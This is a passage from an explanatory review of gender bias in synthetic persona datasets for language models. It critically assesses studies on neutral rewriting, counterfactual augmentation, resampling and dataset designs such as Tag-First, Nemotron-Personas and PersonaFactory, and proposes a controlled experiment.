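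Lower bias scores can also mean that training has damaged the model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared 16 standard language models and found a correlation of 0.75 between language ability and measured bias, since better models also learn stereotypes better. Bartl and Leavy didn't test general ability, so some of the fall in RoBERTa's bias score, from 60.15 to 49.04, could reflect a loss of knowledge. Görge and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on everyday reasoning fell from 60.0% to 53.6% after further training on the original text and to 54.9% after further training on the neutral text, so the training caused the loss rather than the rewriting.

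### UPCS, a test on personas

Chen and Wei (2024), in *UPCS*, tested cleaning on actual persona data. They had language models write personas with eight parts: personality, experience, hobbies, special skills, living environment, habits, cultural background, and external features, which include gender. They then cleaned the personas in three steps:

1. Deletion. GPT-3.5 read every sentence and deleted those it considered biased. A script compared the remaining sentences with a handmade list of biased expressions and sent close matches back to GPT-3.5 for another look.
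2. Filling gaps. Many personas now lacked one or more of the eight parts. The program copied each missing part from the most similar persona, provided that the two were similar enough.
3. Resampling. To make a second set, the program took the personas with their gaps and drew new values for every part except experience from a chosen distribution, such as world population figures for age, race and gender.

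Copying from similar personas could strengthen an occupation-gender association. If a nurse's persona has lost its external features and most of the other nurses are women, the most similar persona is probably a woman's, and copying from it makes the nurse a woman too. Resampling works against this, but it doesn't change the experience part, which may still contain proxies for gender.

Chen and Wei trained the dialogue model P²BOT on the Persona-Chat conversations, replacing the original personas with both of their new persona sets. Fifty human evaluators compared its replies with those of a P²BOT trained on the original personas. They preferred the new version on bias by 55% to 45%, and on fluency by 70% to 30%.

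The result for bias is weak. A 55% share would need nearly 400 independent judgements to differ significantly from 50%. Chen and Wei don't say how many judgements they collected, but every percentage they report from the evaluators is a multiple of five. The percentages may be rounded, or there may have been as few as 20 judgements, in which case a split of 55% to 45% means 11 to 9.

GPT-3.5 also counted biased sentences and found 906 from the new version and 1,075 from the original. This count isn't an independent check, because GPT-3.5 had also cleaned the personas and would probably miss the same stereotypes when counting that it missed when cleaning.

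Chen and Wei also used two toxicity classifiers to rank the replies, with a lower average rank meaning less toxic text. These classifiers detect abuse rather than stereotypes, so a reply like "My wife does all the cooking and I fix the car" would get a low toxicity score.

| Personas used in training | Toxic-BERT | Unbiased-Toxic-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,014.33 | 984.35 |
| Cleaned and filled | 969.66 | 988.48 |
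| Resampled | 991.64 | 988.00 |
| Both new sets | 962.04 | 976.85 |

Chen and Wei write that either new set alone still did better than the original personas. That is true for Toxic-BERT, but on the other classifier each set alone ranked slightly behind the originals. The averages suggest that the ranks ran from 1 to almost 2,000, so a difference of four places is negligible.

The new personas also made the model slightly worse at choosing replies. Hits@1, the percentage of the time it ranked the correct reply first among several candidates, fell from 69.8 to 67.0. This is likely because crowdworkers had written the conversations while playing the original personas. For example, a reply about someone's two dogs is harder to pick out if the persona no longer mentions dogs.

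Like Bartl and Leavy's experiment, UPCS doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning. A language model wrote its new personas in a richer format, so they differ from the originals in much more than cleaning. To isolate that effect, Chen and Wei would have had to train P²BOT on their own personas as they were before GPT-3.5 deleted anything.

### Expressed and encoded bias

A model may stop writing stereotypes without losing the associations behind them. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured both the stereotypes and the associations in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias, taken from several datasets including CrowS-Pairs. This training targeted bias much more directly than neutral rewriting does.

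Expressed bias is what appears in the output. The models continued neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" 60 times for each of 14 jobs, and a larger model labelled each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for a job is

bias(job) = (female − male) / all continuations.

With 45 female, 3 male and 12 neutral continuations, a job would score (45 − 3)/60 = 0.7. To summarise the jobs, the researchers calculated how far they lie from their average *μ*:

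polarisation = average of |bias(job) − *μ*| / (1 + |*μ*|).

This measures differences between jobs, not an overall preference. A model that made everyone a woman would have a polarisation of 0.

Encoded bias is the gender information in the model's internal vectors. The researchers measured where the vector for each neutral sentence lay along a gender direction, as An and colleagues did with first names. If "nurse" and "electrician" lie far apart along this direction, the model represents the jobs as gendered, regardless of what it writes. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the measurement with 200 random directions.

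Fine-tuning greatly reduced expressed bias. In Llama, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. The jobs also moved somewhat closer together along the gender direction, but they stayed further apart than along the random directions. Their order still matched the stereotypes the model had expressed before fine-tuning, and some prompts could bring those stereotypes back.

The encoded information affects what the model writes. When the researchers removed the gender direction from the original Llama's vectors during generation, polarisation fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The information that remains after fine-tuning could therefore still influence the output in situations that the training examples didn't cover.

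Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when the researchers asked Llama for short reading texts for learners of English, but did not reduce it when they asked for bedtime stories about the same jobs. One plausible reason is that the fine-tuning examples came from tests with short, simple formats, while a story needs a main character, usually with a name and a pronoun. This matters for persona data because dataset makers often use personas to generate stories and dialogues. The story result shows that a benchmark gain can fail to carry over, but it covers only one model and 14 jobs, too few to establish how often this happens.

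Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably reduce bias either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step prompts balanced some of the model's internal components, but gender bias remained in its representations and the gap in its answers didn't consistently shrink.

You et al. looked for the neurons behind feminine, masculine and neutral wording in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In their larger dataset, most of these neurons were in the first one to three layers. The researchers then switched off the neurons for two of the forms and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third. The share of words in the requested form never rose by a full percentage point, partly because the instruction alone produced the right form in most cases.

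Neutral wording was the hardest to control. The share of neutral words rose by 0.22 points in Qwen on one dataset, but it fell slightly or didn't change in the other three tests. You et al. acknowledge that their method may pick neurons with other functions, especially for the neutral category. This is plausible because words like "they" and "person" appear in many texts that have nothing to do with avoiding gender. The study counts words, so it doesn't show whether a model that writes "they" has weaker stereotypes.

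### Changing the text during the original training

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned its associations. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the text at an earlier stage. They took partly trained versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and repeated a short stretch of the original training. In documents that mentioned certain stereotyped jobs, they swapped pronouns, changing "he" to "she" near jobs mostly held by men and "she" to "he" near jobs mostly held by women.

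They then tested the models on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", asking whom "she" refers to. Models trained on swapped pronouns showed a smaller gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, for both model sizes and both groups of jobs. A gap remained, so pronouns in the most recent training text were only one cause of the bias.

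The control models saw the same documents in the same order, except for the swapped pronouns, so comparing against them gives much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing against an untouched model. Nadkarni and colleagues also ran each condition three times, because even repeating the same training exactly gave different results. This variation is a reason to be cautious about small differences in studies that ran each condition once.

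Trhlik and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. Counterfactual augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences, made the dataset about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original text plus as many randomly duplicated sentences as the augmentation had added. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly.

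Both experiments show that gendered words in training text affect a model's stereotypes, which supports part of the argument for lexical debiasing. But both experiments added examples that contradict the stereotype. Neutral rewriting only removes examples that confirm or contradict it, and neither experiment shows that this would work as well.

### A decisive experiment on persona data

To find out what cleaning does, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on text generated from different versions of the same persona dataset:

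| Version of the personas | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | Shows the model's existing bias |
| Original | Shows the effect of further training |
| Neutral wording | Compared with the original, shows the effect of rewriting |
| Negative characters removed | Shows the effect of screening, together with that of a smaller dataset |
| Same number removed at random from each job | Separates screening from the loss of data |
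| Neutral wording and negative characters removed | Shows whether the edits work better together |

All the training sets should have the same number of tokens. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), a study of language mistakes in prompts, similarly fine-tuned two models on the same 8,978 answers and varied only the prompts.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to keep the answers fixed. If the same dialogue follows "policeman" in one version and "police officer" in another, any difference in results comes from the persona's wording. But dataset makers usually generate new text from the edited personas. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how the Japanese company NTT DATA used NVIDIA's Japanese personas to turn 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. The model generating the text can assign genders that the personas don't specify, so measuring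 the total effect of cleaning requires a second version of the experiment with newly generated text.

A further round of generation and training could show whether the added genders accumulate. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for biographies, in which a model trained on synthetic texts writes the next set and a fresh model is trained on that set.

To test the results, the researchers should give every model new personas without a stated gender and ask for biographies, dialogues and stories. They could then count the men and women in each job, compare how the texts describe them, and measure the gender direction inside each model. They would also need a test of general ability and a judge other than the model that did the cleaning.

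To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, such as a rise in the share of women from 50% to 53%, the test needs about 4,400 independent texts per condition. Since results also vary between training runs, each condition needs several runs.

A preliminary version could train small models from scratch, with the personas mixed into their training text. If each model took about 30 GPU hours, as in the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, three runs of all six conditions would take around 540 GPU hours, roughly as much as training one standard BERT model. Such small models couldn't write convincing stories, but they could show whether the edits affect learned associations at all before anyone runs a larger test.

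## Neutral, balanced or representative personas

Whether a change in a persona dataset is an improvement depends on what the dataset should look like. Dataset makers pursue three aims that people often confuse:

- Neutral. The text states no gender.
- Balanced. Each job and each trait occurs equally often with each gender.
- Representative. The mix of people matches a real population, such as a country's workforce.

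Each invented dataset below has 100 police officers and 100 nurses. The population to match is that of the same imaginary country as before, where 80% of police officers are men and 90% of nurses are women. In the neutral dataset, gender appears only in the maker's records.

| Dataset | Male police | Female police | Male nurses | Female nurses | Text states gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral only | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 | No |
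| Balanced only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Representative only | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | Yes |

A dataset can be both neutral and balanced. ComperDial probably comes close, since its titles state no gender and the team seems to have assigned genders at random. But a dataset can be both balanced and representative only if men and women actually hold each job in equal numbers, which is rare.

### Arguments for and against each aim

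The best reason for neutral text is that gender is irrelevant to much of what personas do. A persona who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a gender, and mentioning one suggests that it matters. Neutral text also suits people who are neither men nor women.

Neutral wording can hide which group a persona belongs to without removing the differences between groups. If the maker of a neutral dataset deletes the gender records, nobody can check whether its 40 female officers, for example, received different traits from its 60 male ones. Trying to treat people fairly by ignoring their group is known as "fairness through blindness". Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, call it ineffective because proxies can still reveal the group. A model can also add a gender when it writes from a neutral persona.

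Unlike neutral text, balanced text includes examples of policewomen and male nurses. If half of the officers in the training text are women, that text does not make a model more likely to use "he" than "she" for an officer. The main objection to balanced text is that it does not match the facts. Suppose that 30% of male officers and 60% of female officers support a reform. In the imaginary country, where 80% of officers are men, 36% of the police support it (0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 60%), but in the balanced dataset the figure is 45%. Balanced datasets also usually assume two genders. If non-binary people were included as a third, strict balance would make a third of all police officers non-binary, far more than in any real police force.

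Representative text suits simulation, because a forecast of what police officers think needs the right proportion of men and women. But representative text reproduces existing inequality. If discrimination has kept women out of senior police jobs, few senior officers in the dataset will be women, and a model can learn that pattern without learning its cause. The model may then exaggerate the pattern, as van der Linden and colleagues found for truck drivers and electricians.

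### Counterfactual augmentation and resampling

Both of these methods turn an unbalanced dataset into a balanced one. Counterfactual augmentation takes four steps:

1. Copy every persona.
2. Swap the pronouns and titles in the copy. "He" becomes "she" and "Mr" becomes "Ms". As in neutral rewriting, "her" is ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues used a part-of-speech tagger.
3. Swap the first name, gendered job titles and family words. Chen and colleagues' swap list has no names, so their method could turn a text about Alice into one that calls Alice "he".
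4. Correct or remove copies that no longer make sense, such as "He gave birth to twins", and add the rest to the originals.

The third step involves choosing whether to change the partner's gender too. Swapping every gendered word turns "her husband" into "his wife", while swapping only the words about the main character turns it into "his husband".

Augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each persona, so 90 policemen and 10 policewomen become 100 of each. This also balances the traits, because each persona's hobbies and habits now occur once with each gender. A maker who wants more than two genders could add a third copy with "they" and a neutral name.

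Resampling changes how often each persona occurs but not what it contains. Undersampling would keep all 10 policewomen and only 10 of the 90 policemen. Oversampling would repeat each policewoman nine times, so the dataset would have 90 policewomen but only ten different ones. A related method, reweighting, keeps every persona and changes how much it counts in training:

weight = P(gender) · P(job) / P(gender, job).

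If the dataset also has 90 female and 10 male nurses, each policewoman gets a weight of 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05 = 5 and each policeman a weight of 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56, so both groups count as 50 people. None of these three methods balances the traits, so if the original policewomen were more often "caring" than the policemen, they still are after balancing.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected. They trained BERT to recognise 28 occupations and measured two kinds of fairness. Statistical fairness requires equal results for the men and women in the data:

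statistical gap = P(correct | woman, job) − P(correct | man, job).

Causal fairness requires the same result for the same person when only the gender changes. To measure it, they made a female and a male version of each biography by swapping words:

causal gap = P(correct | female version, job) − P(correct | male version, job).

The table gives the typical size of each gap across the occupations, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

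| Method | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Oversampling | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Undersampling | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Reweighting | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Augmentation almost eliminated the causal gap, partly because the test swaps the same words as the training, so the model had learned to ignore them. The statistical gap fell by only 1 point, about as much as results varied between runs. A likely reason is that swapping pronouns in a male surgeon's biography creates a female surgeon with a man's biography, but real female surgeons describe themselves somewhat differently. Reweighting gives more weight to their own biographies, which may be why it reduced the statistical gap further.

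Combining the two methods gave good results on both measures without lowering accuracy. But when the researchers trained BERT to detect toxic comments, resampling and reweighting cut the statistical gap in how often it called a comment toxic from 2.8 points to between 1.2 and 1.5, while raising the causal gap from 0.9 to between 1.3 and 1.7.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple word-count model in which they could turn the influence of gendered words up or down. When they set that influence to zero, the causal gap was zero for every occupation, but a statistical gap remained for most. Neutral rewriting has much the same effect because it removes the gendered words and leaves the context.

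Unlike augmentation and resampling, the remaining methods have a model write new descriptions, which gives the model a chance to add new stereotypes.

### Tag-First

A maker who creates a dataset from scratch can control the genders from the start. Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Tag-First*, have a program choose each persona's attributes before a language model writes anything:

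1. The user lists the attributes and the probability of each value, for example 45% women, 45% men and 10% non-binary people. A chatbot can help with this.
2. The program draws a set of tags for each persona, such as "female", "age 22", "research assistant" and "sailing".
3. A language model looks for contradictions, and the program discards any persona that has one.
4. A language model writes a description based only on the tags.
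5. Another check labels each tag as stated, implied or absent in the description. The program discards the persona if fewer than 90% of its tags are stated or implied.

Chen and Wei's UPCS also drew attributes from chosen distributions, but for existing personas. Tag-First keeps the tags with the finished text, so a researcher always knows which gender the program assigned.

Discarding in steps 3 and 5 can upset the balance. The model in step 3 also checks for highly improbable combinations, and if it classifies a female bricklayer as one, it brings back the association between gender and occupation that the random draw had removed. *NeMo Data Designer* warns that any kind of filtering can skew a balanced dataset.

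Stereotyped wording did return in the descriptions. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 personas with equal chances of being male or female and counted the adjectives:

| Adjective | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| dynamic | 151 | 297 |
| resilient | 45 | 110 |
| vibrant | 295 | 396 |
| strong | 114 | 167 |
| financial | 75 | 46 |

The researchers call the differences marginal because none exceeds about 2 percentage points of all adjectives. "Dynamic", for example, made up 4.6% of the adjectives for women and 2.5% of those for men. But a word that makes up only a small share of the adjectives can't produce a large difference in percentage points. "Dynamic" was 1.8 times as common for women as for men, and "resilient" was 2.3 times as common.

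Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, "Hispanic" was 1.5 times as common for men, even though the program drew ethnicity separately from gender. The differences for "dynamic" and "resilient" are larger and probably real. Both words are compliments, so screening out negative traits would not remove them.

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues suggest adding personality tags, such as "analytical", so that the model relies less on its own associations, and deliberately pairing women with fields such as finance. They haven't tested either idea. A simpler option, as with the German résumés, is to add the gender and name only after the model has written the description.

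### Nemotron-Personas

NVIDIA's collection aims to be representative. *NeMo Data Designer* reports that a language model working alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the American population, so the company draws the basic facts from official statistics. Meyer and Corneil describe four stages:

1. A program draws scores for five personality traits and turns each score into a short description.
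2. A probabilistic graphical model, which is a network of linked probabilities, draws a person's age, sex, education, job, marital status and location. For the American personas, the probabilities come mainly from census tables.
3. A language model receives these facts, a name and the personality descriptions. It writes about the person's cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies.
4. A further call to a language model turns this material into nine descriptions, including one about work, one about sport and one about food.

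The second stage needs simplifying assumptions because no table covers every combination of facts. The dataset card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), gives one example:

P(job | location, education, age, sex) = P(job | education, age, sex).

Under this assumption, a 40-year-old man with a high school diploma is as likely to work in fishing in Kansas as in Alaska. The dataset can still reproduce the national association between jobs and sex, because occupation is still conditioned on sex, but it can't reproduce local differences unless they result from age or education. If police forces in large cities recruit more women than rural ones do, the dataset may not reflect that.

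The card also states that the Census Bureau has no comprehensive statistics on gender apart from sex. The dataset therefore records each person's sex as male or female, so it can't show how many non-binary people there are or what jobs they do.

Personas based on official statistics don't necessarily match the population either. Bae found that gender and occupation were less strongly associated in the Korean edition than in the workforce.

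The personality scores seem to be balanced rather than representative. Meyer and Corneil give a single distribution for everyone, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, even though real women and men differ in neuroticism.

Stereotypes can enter in the third stage, because the language model has the person's name and sex when it writes the hobbies and goals. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes, but Cao and colleagues found that a similar instruction had no significant effect. The quality checks on NVIDIA's card cover age, marital status, education and the variety of jobs. They don't compare men's and women's hobbies, so they can't show whether the instruction works. Other researchers could test this by comparing the hobbies of men and women in the same job, since the dataset stores sex, occupation and a list of hobbies in separate fields.

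### PersonaFactory

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents 743,010 profiles created to make the user's side of training conversations more varied. The profiles are 48.9% female, 49.1% male and 2.0% non-binary, which the paper describes as close to balanced by construction.

These totals don't show whether each occupation is also balanced by gender. In early versions, the most common Swiss occupations were watchmaker and software engineer, so the researchers began to draw each person's occupation independently of region. If they also draw it independently of gender, each of the 575 occupations should have nearly equal numbers of men and women, and an average of about 26 non-binary people. That is enough to include non-binary people in a test but too few for precise results about a single occupation.

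PersonaFactory's personas are younger, better educated and more skilled with technology than a representative population. Indonesia also has more profiles (27,004) than China or India, although each of those countries has about five times as many people.

Language models then write the rest of each profile, with the gender in the prompt. The instructions address stereotypes more specifically than NVIDIA's. If a writing habit would fit most people of the persona's gender, region or education level, the model has to choose a more personal one. A separate model judged the profiles and flagged only 0.2% for more than slight stereotyping. This suggests that crude stereotypes are rare, but the judge scores one profile at a time, so it misses differences between groups, as a sentiment screen does.

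Another test by the researchers suggests that gender can affect the style of the text. Models rewrote messages for personas with only one attribute. When that attribute was gender, a judge found that the style matched the persona in 82% of the rewrites. Someone's gender gives little information about how they type, so the models probably relied on generalisations about men and women. However, the match rates for the other seven attributes, including hobbies, were all between 80% and 82%, so the judge may have approved most rewrites whatever the persona.

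### Which aim fits which use

For dialogue training, balanced genders with neutral job titles are the best choice. The conversations need variety, but they don't need to match the workforce. Many also need names, so leaving gender out is impractical. The evidence for this is indirect. Nadkarni et al. and Trhlik et al. reduced bias with text that contradicted stereotypes, but neither used persona data.

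Population simulation needs personas that are representative, including in their opinions. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, note that giving a model a list of demographic facts can encourage stereotyped answers. Their method starts from a real person's posts on the social network Bluesky. A model turns the posts into a life story, and a model playing that person then answers questions about gender, age and other attributes. A program then matches the personas to the participants in a real survey.

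In one American survey, the distance between the simulated and the real answers was 0.38, against 0.43 for an earlier method that invented the life stories. The human baseline was 0.08, so the simulation was still far from accurate. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap in accuracy between the best and worst simulated groups shrank by up to 25%. Their method infers gender from the story instead of writing a story to fit a gender, but a model may still use stereotypes when it makes that inference.

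Bias testing works best with balanced personas, because a comparison between men and women needs enough of both. With 50 male and 50 female nurses, the standard error of the difference between their average results is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20 standard deviations. With 10 men and 90 women, it is √(1/10 + 1/90) = 0.33. A tester would need about 280 nurses with that uneven split to match the precision of 100 balanced ones. Neutral personas are useful for testing what gender a model adds when the text gives none.

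Matched pairs, which differ only in gender, and personas with separately written descriptions can give opposite results, so a tester should use both. Chen and colleagues' word-count model recognised female DJs 11.5 percentage points less often than male DJs. But when the researchers changed only the gendered words, it recognised the female versions 0.8 points more often, so matched pairs alone would have missed the disadvantage.
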